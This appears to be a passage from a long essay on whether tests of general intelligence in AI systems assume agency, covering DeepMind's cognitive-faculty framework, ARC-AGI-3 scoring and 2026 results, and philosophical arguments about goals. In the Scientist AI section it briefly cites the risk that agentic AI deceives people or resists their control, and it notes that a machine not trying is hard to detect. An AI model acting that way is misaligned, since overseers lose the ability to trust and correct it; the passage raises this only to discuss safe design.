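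Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one of ten faculties has significant weaknesses. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, one person in 11 would be. Most people would therefore have significant weaknesses by this standard, and a system that met it would be better rounded than a typical adult.

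They have not published a profile of any real system. Their examples are hypothetical, and they say good tests are still scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Ability, tendency and executive functions

Burnell and colleagues set out to measure what a system can do. They leave its tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks or its usual approach to problems, for separate study. Some of the abilities they include still involve goals, although leaving out tendencies seems to set agency aside. They define executive functions as abilities that "enable goal-directed behavior", and list six: setting and maintaining goals, planning, inhibiting habitual responses, switching between tasks, resolving conflicts between goals or responses, and working memory. Goals appear in other faculties too, such as selective attention, which means focusing on what is relevant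 to current goals.

Most of these abilities do not require the system to have goals of its own. To test planning, the tester can describe a trip and ask for a plan. To test inhibition, the tester can show the word "red" in blue ink and ask for the colour of the ink. To test whether a system maintains a goal, the tester can give it a long task full of distractions, such as the useless key that Arghal and colleagues put in their grids. In each case the instructions supply the goal, and the score measures how well the system's behaviour serves it.

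Setting goals is different, because proposing a goal on request is not the same as adopting one unprompted. A tester could ask a system to propose a goal, for example for the town with the closing shops, and have experts mark the answer, but this wouldn't show whether the system adopts goals without being asked. If it never does, it may lack the ability or just tend to wait for instructions. Testers usually find out which by asking for the behaviour, but here the request would supply the initiative they want to observe. Prospective memory, which Burnell and colleagues list under memory, raises the same difficulty. It is the ability to remember to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk on a visit to the shop, and a reminder at the shop door would spoil the test. For abilities like these, a tester can't separate what a system can do from what it tends to do.

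The framework treats agency mainly as something to measure. Any system may take the tests, and one without goals of its own will at worst score low on some of them. But whoever decides to include goal setting among the abilities tested has already made an assumption about agency. A system that never sets goals may then be unable to get a perfect profile, however well it does everything else. Even if every system with a perfect profile turned out to set its own goals, that would not show that general intelligence requires agency, because the choice of tests may have guaranteed the result, just as it would be guaranteed if only agents could take the tests.

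Suppose a system outperforms 99% of people at everything except setting goals. It can answer hard questions in any field and carry out any project that somebody describes, including the planning, but then it waits to be given another. Hendrycks and colleagues have no task for goal setting, so the system could score 100% on their test and count as AGI. Under DeepMind's framework, the result depends on how the tester combines the scores for the six executive functions. Five scores of 95 and one of 0 average 79, which could still be above the human median. If the tester counts goal setting separately, the system fails, and Burnell and colleagues say that a system behind people in any faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence".

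That is true as a comparison with people, but calling the system narrow or unintelligent would be misleading. The description "generally capable, but does not set its own goals" would be more accurate and more useful to a buyer, since the weakness rules the system out for running a company unsupervised but hardly matters for answering doctors' questions.

A system that did badly on all six executive functions could not plan or hold intermediate results in memory, so it would probably also do badly at problem solving, and its limits would show in tasks that people set for it. But some of these weaknesses may be easy to fix from outside the model. If a model loses track of its task after an hour, for example, an engineer could add a short program that repeats the instruction every ten minutes. Burnell and colleagues test the whole system, so its score for maintaining goals would rise even though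 the model had not changed.

### Measuring generality and dropping "intelligence"

In November 2025, Dhar and colleagues argued that researchers should measure generality alone instead of trying to measure intelligence. They distinguish three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI and think evaluation needs only the first, *generality*, which is that a system should do well on many tasks. The other two are *stability*, the assumption that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and *realism*, the assumption that a real property called intelligence explains success on those tasks.

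Part of their evidence is that scores on intelligence tests do not reliably predict other results. Models that did better on Chollet's ARC puzzles did not always do better on LMArena, where people choose between two models' answers, or on practical tasks such as answering programming questions. This counts against using one puzzle test to measure all abilities, but it is weaker evidence that no common ability exists, because people on LMArena may choose an answer for its friendly tone.

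They also offer a mathematical reason for testing many tasks. The bound on the gap between a system's measured average and its true average over the whole range of tasks shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so it is about ten times tighter for 100 tasks than for one. This bound applies to new tasks only if they come from the same range as the old ones.

Their average, the score to expect on a task drawn at random, requires only a scoring standard. Their measure of how success varies with difficulty is less satisfactory. If ψ(h) is a system's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks it succeeds on, they define the spread S by

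S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

and generality as 1/S. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 10. Their spreads are 0.82 and 9.1, so the first has a generality of 1.2 and the second only 0.11, although the second can do everything the first can and much more. The formula rewards a system for having its successes close together, and a system that can do very little will do well by that standard. A tester would have to report it alongside the average.

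Testers who drop the word "intelligence" still have to choose which tasks to include, but the choice is easier to see. A system that waits for instructions will get a lower average if the battery includes tasks in which it has to find its own goals. The averages with and without those tasks can both be correct, because each describes performance on a stated range of tasks, and testers can report either one without claiming that agency is or is not part of intelligence.

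## Interactive tests that do not state the goal: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 simple video games that the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released in March 2026 as the successor to his ARC puzzles. Nobody tells the player what the objects on the screen are, what the controls do or what counts as winning, so every game requires the system to find out the goal. A system that can only carry out detailed instructions, however well, should therefore do badly.

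### The game LS20

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares, each in one of 16 colours. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists the possible actions: five keys, an undo key and a click on any square. Each game uses only some of these, and the game waits for the player to act.

In LS20, the player moves around a small map. The screen shows one figure in its lower left corner, another at one place on the map, and a white plus on the floor. When the player steps on the plus, the figure in the corner turns. The player has to work out that this figure is a key, and that they can enter the place on the map only if the figure there matches the key in shape, colour and orientation (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026, *Guessing Without Momentum*). There are six shapes, four colours and four orientations, which make 96 possible keys. Later levels add tiles that change the key's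 colour or shape.

The first level of each game is an easy introduction. Pressing keys at random wins the first level of LS20 about once in 355 attempts. The designers leave out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players have to rely on basic ideas about objects, space and movement. People still guess the goal of a game. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study in which people talked while they played, one participant identified a likely goal in a maze game before reaching it.

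### Four abilities

The foundation wants to test four abilities. *Exploration* means getting information by acting, such as stepping on the plus to see what happens. *Modelling* means turning observations into general rules that predict what will happen next. *Goal-setting* means identifying, without instructions, a state worth reaching. *Planning and execution* means finding a series of actions that leads to that state and correcting it after a surprise.

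The term "goal-setting" overstates what the games require, which is to infer a goal the designers chose. According to the technical paper, the system is supposed to choose its target partly from "its own intrinsic drive". But each level has only one win condition, and a player who sets a different goal, such as visiting every square on the map, scores nothing for achieving it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, describes the ability more modestly as identifying target states "with only sparse rewards".

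The official instructions supply part of the goal. They begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and then explain how to submit an action. A system can follow them without a goal of its own, but it has to respond to the word "win" by looking for something that might count as winning.

### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline. If h is the baseline for a level and a is the number of actions in which the system completes it, then

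level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

The formula would allow a score of up to 132%, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. A level the system doesn't complete scores 0. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think for any length of time between them.

Because the ratio is squared, wasted actions lower the score sharply. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%.

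Later levels also count for more, because level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a game has six levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. A system completes level 1 in 40 actions, level 2 in 20 and level 3 in 40, but never completes level 4. Its scores on the three levels are 0.25, 1 and 0.25, so its score for the game is

(1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 3/21 = 14%

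Another rule caps a game's score at the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 6/21, or 29%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

To save money, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. Completing the level after that would earn less than 4%, so the rule hardly changes the scores. However, some systems that scored zero may have been about to find the goal when they were stopped.

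The instructions don't mention that the number of actions affects the score, so a system that takes extra actions to explore unknowingly loses points. Aioanei and colleagues studied 18 recordings of people who completed LS20. After turning the key for the first time, nine turned it again before entering the goal. Aioanei and colleagues suggest that a drive to understand might explain this, but note that the players could have had other reasons. If the baseline is 15 actions and a player uses two more to take a second look, the score for the level falls from 100% to 78%. In one of the language model's games, by contrast, the model treated the plus as an object it had picked up and headed straight for the goal, which opened because the key happened to match.

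### The human baseline

The foundation recorded 486 members of the public playing 414 candidate games in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. Participants received between $115 and $140, plus $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game, playing it only once, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level.

At first, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's number of actions. In April 2026 the foundation replaced this with the median among players who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could know which option was better, and that choice determined whether they could still finish in the fewest actions. The old baseline therefore partly measured luck. The foundation also raised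 the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that very good play on some levels could make up for one poor level. Together these changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

At launch, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the human score as 100%, which means that some people can complete every game, not that a typical person can. In the foundation's published data for the 25 public games, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). The median also excludes everyone who failed to complete the level, so a system that matches it is as efficient as a typical *successful* player.

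### Results from March to December 2026

In March 2026, the best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation tested them without tools on 55 "semi-private" games, which it doesn't publish. It later examined recordings of newer models and reported in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that they often saw what an action did but failed to turn this into a general rule, or mistook the game for a different one.

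Some of the difficulty came from the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions.

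*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) went further and let models write programs that simulate each game. Two models reached 100% on the public games this way, but those games are easier than the others, and the researchers could study them in advance.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. The table shows how much the conditions matter.

| 2026 | System | Games | What it keeps from turn to turn | Score |
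|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Its written replies | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 with Tycho | Public | A full record of play and its own programs | 100% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Notes it chooses to keep | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Its own reasoning, condensed when long | 99.9% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort when it could keep its reasoning. With these settings, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. At low effort, it scored 98.0% when it could keep its reasoning and 17.5% when it had to rely on notes, so a tester who saw only the lower score would have badly underestimated the model. ARC Prize now reports results both with preserved reasoning and with notes. It does not treat the high scores as proof of general intelligence,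 because the games are small and have fixed rules and goals.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) adds that it did so in the condition that preserves its reasoning. It also reports that the research group Tufa Labs won the foundation's competition for freely available systems with 72.56%. Competitors had to play 110 hidden games within nine hours on a single graphics processor, without internet access, so their scores aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

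### What a score of zero can mean

A score near 100% means the system found the win conditions and reached them efficiently, whether or not it wanted anything. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, the tester doesn't first have to decide whether the system is an agent.

Testers can't tell from a score of 0 alone whether a system lacks intelligence or agency. A system that knows exactly what every action in LS20 will do, but has no tendency to bring about one result rather than another, would wander around the map until the tester stopped it, and score 0. A system that learns nothing about the game would also score 0, as would one that searches hard for the goal but guesses wrong.

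The foundation did make this kind of distinction for people. It excluded sessions in which participants rushed through the games with little effort, which it attributed to a misunderstanding about the pay. It has no similar rule for machines, perhaps because it is much harder to tell when a machine isn't trying.

Claude Opus 4.8's attempt at a game called sk48 is a real example of accurate modelling with a score of zero. The model wrote a program that reproduced every movement it had seen so far of a gripper and some coloured blocks. It then used a picture at the edge of the screen to guess what the goal might be, planned a way to reach each candidate and carried out the plans. None of the guesses was right, and after 314 actions the model had not completed any level. It looked for the goal but failed to identify it, and its failed attempts showed that it was pursuing a goal, as the frog's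 attempts to get out of the jar did.

More accurate prediction also didn't reliably lead to higher scores across whole sets of games. Lehmann and colleagues compared different ways of maintaining the simulation programs. When the harness required a repair after each wrong prediction, the programs predicted 88% of ordinary moves correctly. When repairs were left to the model, the programs predicted only 16% correctly. The model scored 83% with the accurate programs and 88% with the inaccurate ones. Each figure comes from one run, so the order of the scores could be due to chance, but the large gain in accuracy clearly didn't produce a similar gain in score. The comparison is less useful for newer models, which average more than 98% on the public games under every arrangement.

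### Stating the goal and asking for predictions

A tester could learn more about a score of zero by giving the system the same levels in three forms. In the original form, the system has to find the goal. In the second, the tester states the win condition, for example "make the figure in the corner match the one on the map, then go there", but doesn't explain the controls or the tiles. In the third, the system watches a recording of somebody else's play instead of playing, and predicts what the screen will show after further actions. The games contain no chance events, so each prediction has one correct answer.

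Every system should see the same recordings, because a system that explored only one corner of the map may never have found the tile that changes colours. Each form should use a different copy of the system, so that what it learns in one form can't help it in another. The table shows how a tester might interpret a score of zero in the original form.

| Score with the goal stated | Predictions | Likely explanation |
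|---|---|---|
| High | Accurate | It didn't find the goal, or didn't look for it |
| Low | Accurate | It can't plan or explore well enough, or doesn't act on the stated goal |
| Low | Poor | It can't work out how the game behaves, or doesn't try to |

The tester can check the first explanation by looking at how the system played. Repeated attempts to reach different states, as in sk48, suggest that it was looking for the goal. If it made no such attempts, the tester can show it a recording that stops just before a level ends and ask what would complete the level. A correct answer would mean that the system can infer goals but doesn't do so unprompted.

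The comparison can't show what a system knows if the system ignores both stated goals and questions, because it will fail all three forms regardless. Stating the goal also makes the levels easier for people, so the tester would need a new human baseline before comparing scores on the first two forms.

No published study appears to have run the full comparison on ARC-AGI-3. Lehmann and colleagues measured predictions separately from scores, but they tested the programs the models wrote during play and didn't state the goals. They also mention WorldTest, a test design in which a system first explores without reward and then receives prediction and planning tasks.

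The closest result comes from *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026), which introduces 70 games in which the screen is a short string of text and the player again has to discover both the rules and the win conditions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of them. It won 69 when it was given a short description of the rules and the win condition, without any advice on strategy. So in nearly all the games it had lost, the model could plan and act well enough to win once it knew the rules and the goal.

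Battleday and colleagues gave the model the rules and the win condition together, so their result doesn't show which of the two it had been missing. Running the same games with only the win condition, and then with only the rules, would show this.

They also translated five of the ARC-AGI-3 games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won all five in about as many steps as people needed. The same model had scored 0.4% on the official test in March. The official games were harder and the model saw them as grids, so the results aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that some of the low scores in March came from trouble reading the grids, which has little to do with finding a goal or wanting one.

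## Whether general intelligence requires agency

If only agents can be generally intelligent, a test that admits only agents does not exclude any generally intelligent system. Excluding the Bayesian reasoner that diagnoses illnesses better than any doctor would then do no harm, because the reasoner is not an agent and so could not be generally intelligent.

The claim that general intelligence requires agency can mean that a system needs agency to acquire general intelligence, that it needs agency to display it, or that agency is part of what general intelligence is. People need water to learn to swim and to show that they can, but a swimmer standing on a beach can still swim. If systems need agency only to acquire general intelligence, one that later lost its agency could still pass a test. If they need agency only to display general intelligence, non-agents would fail every test, though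 some of them might be generally intelligent. A tester can be sure that every non-agent lacks general intelligence only if agency is part of the concept.

Suppose a system answers any question at expert level and, like a doctor, asks for more information when it needs it, but does nothing unless someone asks it a question. Call it the oracle. Anyone who thinks general intelligence requires agency has to say what the oracle lacks.

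### Goals that come from being alive

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no algorithm can be generally intelligent. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, develops the argument and concludes that there is "without agency no true general intelligence". Their premises are roughly these:

1. General intelligence includes setting one's own goals.
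2. A system can set its own goals only if it wants something, and it can want something only if it has needs.
3. Only a system that makes and maintains itself has needs.
4. Algorithms do not make or maintain themselves.

A living cell illustrates premise 3. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats, some of which form a membrane. The membrane controls what enters and leaves, which preserves the conditions that let the proteins fold correctly and the metabolism keep running. Biologists call this self-making *autopoiesis*. If the cycle stops, the cell falls apart, so some things are good for it and others bad. Jaeger therefore regards staying alive as every organism's first goal, one that nobody had to give it. A bacterium swimming towards food has this kind of agency, which does not require a mind. A chess program lacks this agency because its programmers chose its objective and it does nothing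 to sustain itself.

Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's inputs completely determine its outputs, so that nothing it does comes from the history of its own organisation. *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answers that such a history is just memory, which language models have in their weights. This is a fair reply to that remark, but it does not address premise 3, because memory is not self-maintenance.

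Premise 1 is the weakest, and it is the only one that links general intelligence to agency. The others explain why machines lack agency. Roli and colleagues take Premise 1 from a list by Roitblat, which also includes reasoning, learning, common sense and coping with ambiguity. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) likewise counts autonomy and self-motivation among the attributes of general intelligence. Jaeger defends the list by arguing that problem solving alone is too narrow to capture the everyday meaning of the term.

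Bakshi (2026) points out in *What General Intelligence Requires* that human intelligence is the only example of general intelligence anyone can study. People set their own goals, but that does not show that general intelligence requires doing so. To separate what general intelligence needs from what people merely happen to have, Bakshi defines it as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain. A property then counts as necessary only if a system without it would fall short in a significant range of domains. By that standard, goal-setting is a doubtful requirement, because a system can acquire and use skills to serve goals that people give it.

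One can also accept the biological claim and still reject premise 1. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) agree that probably only organisms are fully autonomous, self-producing agents at present, but they suggest that general intelligence might come from systems that nobody designs or describes as agents.

### Improvising with somebody else's goal

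Roli and colleagues' second argument, which does not depend on a list, is that generally intelligent beings improvise, and that only a being with goals can recognise the opportunities to do so, which they call *affordances*. Someone with a leaking ceiling, for example, may wrap a cork in a waxed rag, push it into the hole and tape it in place. An engine block can serve as a paperweight or crack open a coconut, and nobody can list all its uses in advance or deduce one from another. A robot that bumped into the engine block might discover that it is hard and sharp, but would have no way of knowing that this matters more than the fact that the block can be moved to the left.

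According to this argument, agency is necessary for something nearly everyone would expect of a generally intelligent system. Its weakest premise is that the goal has to be the system's own. A plumber on the telephone could suggest the cork and the rag without caring about the ceiling, because the caller's problem determines what is relevant, and the oracle could do the same.

Roli and colleagues say machines can't do this even with a goal, because they can only combine properties that their designers have already defined. They extend this claim to mathematics, where they say insight is not algorithmic. GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath and in the ARC-AGI-3 games are hard to reconcile with these claims.

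Roli and colleagues anticipate such results. They argue that whatever a learning program discovers was implicit from the start, because its designers choose its training and decide what counts as improvement. But if "implicit" covers everything a system might learn from its training, no discovery by a machine could count against their claim.

They take more seriously the objection that nobody may be able to tell real agency from a sophisticated imitation by observing a system. They reply that their theory explains more than its rivals, including how organisms repair themselves. Even if that is true, it doesn't help a tester who has only a system's answers. The tester would have to find out whether the system makes and maintains itself, and its score would be irrelevant.

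More recently, Jaeger has emphasised the ability to judge which problems are worth solving. This is the main theme of *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a later paper by Jaeger and others, and it came up again in July 2026 on the Brain Inspired podcast episode *Agency and the Cyborg Myth*. The oracle can also give an expert answer if the mayor asks which of the town's problems matters most, but perhaps nothing matters to the oracle itself.

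### A wide range of desires

Jebari and Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, connect generality with desires. Their main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess by playing against itself. They argue as follows:

1. Acting takes both beliefs and desires. Beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations, and improving the map does not provide a destination.
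2. An agent is general to the extent that its desires are *productive*, meaning that they can direct its behaviour in many kinds of situations.
3. New desires come only from existing desires or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
4. A desire cannot produce another that is more productive than itself.

A rabbit's hunger is productive because it leads to a desire for whatever food the rabbit finds. AlphaZero's desire to arrange pieces into a winning position applies only to a chessboard. If AlphaZero had the broader desire to win chess matches, it might try to persuade people to play against it. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that a specialised agent cannot become a general one by itself, however good it gets at its speciality.

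Their conclusion is about general *agency*, and they call it a mistake to treat agency as an aspect of intelligence. They consider AlphaZero superintelligent at chess but not a general agent, and cats general agents but not superintelligent. Their argument supports a link between agency and general intelligence only if a system can't be intelligent about things it has no desires about.

Premise 3 is the weakest. Someone replying to the paper online asked how a system could ever acquire its first desire in a new area. Training is one answer. A network trained to play the video game StarCraft may want to win, although it wanted nothing before. An observer could treat the training procedure as an outside influence on the network, or could count the two as a single system that acquired a new desire by itself. Whether generality came from inside or outside therefore depends on what the observer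 counts as the system.

The reply also criticises Jebari and Lundborg's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to change the world in line with its own desires. On this definition, a rock that had the goal of behaving like a rock would be superintelligent. Legg and Hutter's definition, by contrast, concerns the ability to achieve goals in general.

It is also unclear whether the oracle has desires, which Jebari and Lundborg define as dispositions to do whatever one believes will bring something about. If the oracle desires to answer whatever people ask, that desire is very productive, because it directs the oracle's behaviour in medicine, law and cookery. The oracle would then be a fairly general agent, although it never starts anything. If it has no desires, then a system can be competent in every field without them. In either case, the range of its answers comes from the range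 of questions people ask.

### The argument in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models are already generally intelligent. They start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They don't expect machines to be infallible or to master every field, since nobody expects that of a person.

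Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence for general intelligence that Chen and colleagues consider. The first includes basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people make. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

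*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on Daily Nous, discusses a passage whose writers argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy." They agree that language models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents usually wait for a user to give them a task. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that gives accurate answers only when consulted. They add that people have both intelligence and autonomy, which makes the two easy to confuse, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility.

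Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, found this reply much too brief. Conner thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Someone who believes this will say that the Oracle of Delphi is intelligent but not *generally* intelligent. The comparison illustrates Chen and colleagues' view but gives an opponent little reason to accept it.

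Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call a requirement anthropocentric when critics base it on something humans do with their bodies. The same problem arises for agency. Deciding what to do with a free afternoon seems to be a cognitive task, and by their own account language models don't set themselves such tasks. The word "almost" in their definition allows exceptions, but they need a reason to make an exception for this task.

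The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, because a giant look-up table like Block's could pass the test without being intelligent. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, similarly traces the article's conclusion to functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mental state is what it does. Requiring agency would not answer these objections to judging intelligence by behaviour if the tester also judged agency by behaviour, because a large enough table could control a robot that starts projects unasked. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects instead that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and doubts that the article's question is a good one.

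### Scientist AI and the choice of what to study

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building something close to the oracle. They want the benefits of very capable AI without the danger that a system with its own goals will deceive people or resist their control. Their *Scientist AI* would have two parts. The first generates theories about what causes what. The second answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, with weights much like those in Solomonoff's predictor. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.7 and its only rival has a probability of 0.3. If a drug has a 90% chance of working under the first theory and a 20% chance under the second, the answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, or 69%.

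Bengio and colleagues say that an agent needs intelligence, some means of affecting the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to minimise log loss has no such preference, but it acquires one if its makers give one category twice the weight of another. The proposed Scientist AI would have no preferences and could only report probabilities. On this account, a system can be intelligent without being an agent. The proposal is a research plan, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far tried the methods only on fairly short theories in particular fields.

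Real scientists also decide what to investigate. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) write that "inquiry is a form of agency", because anyone who acts on an expectation is also testing it. This suggests that a Scientist AI would become an agent once it chose its own inquiries.

Bengio and colleagues answer that a system can design experiments just by making predictions. Somebody could ask a predictor how informative each experiment would be on the box with eight switches, one of which controls a lamp. The predictor can calculate that turning on four switches would provide 1 bit of information on average, turning on one would provide 0.54 bits, and turning on all eight would provide none. It doesn't need to prefer any result to calculate this, and a person can then carry out the most informative experiment.

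But a person also decided to study the lamp. The amount of information a topic offers is a poor guide to whether it is worth studying. Finding out whether a drug works provides at most 1 bit, whereas turning over a shuffled pack of cards provides about 226 bits. A system that chose its own topics would need some standard for what is worth knowing, and if it acted to meet that standard, it would be at least a candidate for agency. The objection therefore counts against a Scientist AI that chooses what to study, but not against one that compares experiments on a topic somebody else has chosen.

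Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could easily turn their system into an agent, and they propose safeguards against this. The user would repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have other software carry out each answer, and feed the results back in. This arrangement suggests that agency and intelligence can come from different components, since the added software could be very simple while the original system supplied nearly all the intelligence.

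### Learning by acting

Chai and Railton mainly discuss how intelligence develops. They call agency "a core element" of how AI systems can become more intelligent. An agent acts on an expectation, compares it with the result, and corrects its view of the world. They think agency and intelligence evolved together in this way. A sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system, can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle on a reef. Later organisms could solve a much wider range of problems. AlphaZero improved as its developers removed human input, because it could learn from the results of its own moves.

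This is good evidence that acting helps a system learn, but weaker evidence that a system *must* act to learn. Language models learn to do a great deal from text before they take any actions in the world. But much of that text records what people found out by acting, so agency may have been necessary in those people but not in the model. AlphaZero also didn't need to set its own goals, since its developers chose the game.

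Even if every system has to learn by acting, it may not need agency afterwards. Bengio and colleagues mention people with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. Such people show that intelligence can outlast the ability to act, but they still want things, so they don't show that it can outlast having goals. An engineer could come closer to testing whether it can by taking a system that had learned through action and removing the part that chooses what to do, while keeping the part that makes predictions.

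### What the oracle lacks

Suppose the oracle's owner connects it to sensors around the house, a clock that prompts it once a minute to say whether anything needs doing, and a program that carries out its answer. The oracle now detects a gas leak, treats it as more urgent than a dripping tap and calls an engineer, without anyone in the house asking it anything. It would be odd if the clock and a simple program had made it generally intelligent when it wasn't before, because it could already work out what needed doing and they gave it initiative.

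Jaeger could reply that the oracle still isn't generally intelligent, because it serves its owner's interests and nothing matters to it. But the oracle could give the same answers and take the same actions if things did matter to it. One can define "general intelligence" to include having a stake in what happens, but then the term no longer describes only what a system can do.

Chen and colleagues' case is also harder to make than their comparison with Delphi suggests, because answering *any* question at expert level is extremely demanding. Someone negotiating a contract might ask the oracle what to do next at every stage for a month. To answer well, the oracle would have to plan, remember what the client wanted and recognise when the plan was failing. These abilities are among the executive functions in DeepMind's framework, and a system that could only state facts would lack them. General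 intelligence therefore seems to require many of the skills that agents use to pursue goals, even if the goals can come from somebody else.

The oracle can display nearly all of these skills by answering questions. The exceptions include skills that depend on speed, such as catching a falling glass, because there is no time to ask for advice. They also include starting something without being asked, which the oracle never does.

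Whether to call the oracle generally intelligent is partly a choice about words, and no experiment will settle it. But researchers have a practical reason to keep agency out of the definition. Chai and Railton claim that acting makes systems more intelligent, and researchers can test this causal claim only if they measure intelligence and agency separately.

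## Designing and defending a criterion that does not assume agency

A tester who wants to measure intelligence and agency separately needs a test of general intelligence that a system could pass without being an agent. The weaknesses of existing tests suggest five requirements for the tester:

1. State where the system ends, and through which channels it receives inputs and sends outputs.
2. Score the outputs by a published standard and not by the system's own goals.
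3. Choose the range of tasks and their weights before testing anything, and draw new tasks from that range once the system is finished.
4. Try several kinds of elicitation, such as instructions, worked examples, reward and reversed reward.
5. Report agency as a separate score.

### Meeting the requirements

A thought experiment in Block (1981), *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, shows why the boundary of the tested system matters. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so in effect they play each other. He is certain to score one point out of two, from either a win and a loss or two draws, even if he barely knows the rules. A program that only repeats its input could do the same. A tester who declares that Jones is the system therefore has to cut him off from other players during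 the test.

The range of tasks does not have to be permanent. Legg and Hutter noted in 2006 that people once regarded some memory and calculation tasks as hallmarks of intelligence, though they are trivial for a computer. A tester can choose a new range every few years, as long as nobody changes it after seeing the scores. Dhar and colleagues illustrate the danger of a permanent range with an engineer who assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and so designs a sports robot that fails at polo.

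Trying many prompts can also inflate a program's score by luck. Suppose a program answers 20 true-or-false questions at random. If the tester tries 1,000 prompts, the best result will almost certainly have at least 16 right answers. The tester can avoid this by choosing a prompt on practice questions and then using it once on 20 new ones, where the program will get about 10 right.

No single number measures agency either. A tester could report how often a system starts a task without being asked, how well a goal predicts its behaviour, or how much of its ability it uses on a task set by someone else. A system may score high on one measure and low on another, so the tester has to say which one the agency score refers to.

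### The goal-substitution check

A system may get a high score only because the one thing it does happens to match the tester's standard. To find out, the tester can run a *goal-substitution check*, which means changing what counts as success, telling the system, and seeing whether it adapts to the new standard.

Suppose a tester shows a system hundreds of menus, each with ten dishes priced in ten different currencies. The tester asks for the cheapest dish on half of the menus and the most expensive dish on the other half. The table shows how often four imaginary systems pick the cheapest dish.

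| System | When asked for the cheapest | When asked for the dearest |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the tester asks | 90% | 1% |
| Always looks for the cheapest | 90% | 90% |
| Does the opposite of what the tester asks | 1% | 90% |
| Picks at random | 10% | 10% |

If the tester asked only for the cheapest dish, the obedient system would look just like the one that always picks the cheapest, and the contrary system would look worse than the random one. With both requests, the tester can see that every system except the random one can compare prices across currencies, but only the obedient and contrary systems have shown that they can put this skill to more than one use. The tester could then ask for the most filling dish under £10, or for three dishes that together cost exactly £30.

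The tester does not have to explain the task in words, since a few examples of correct choices, or a reward for each correct choice, may be enough. With a text predictor, the tester could title the page "Menus with the most expensive dish circled".

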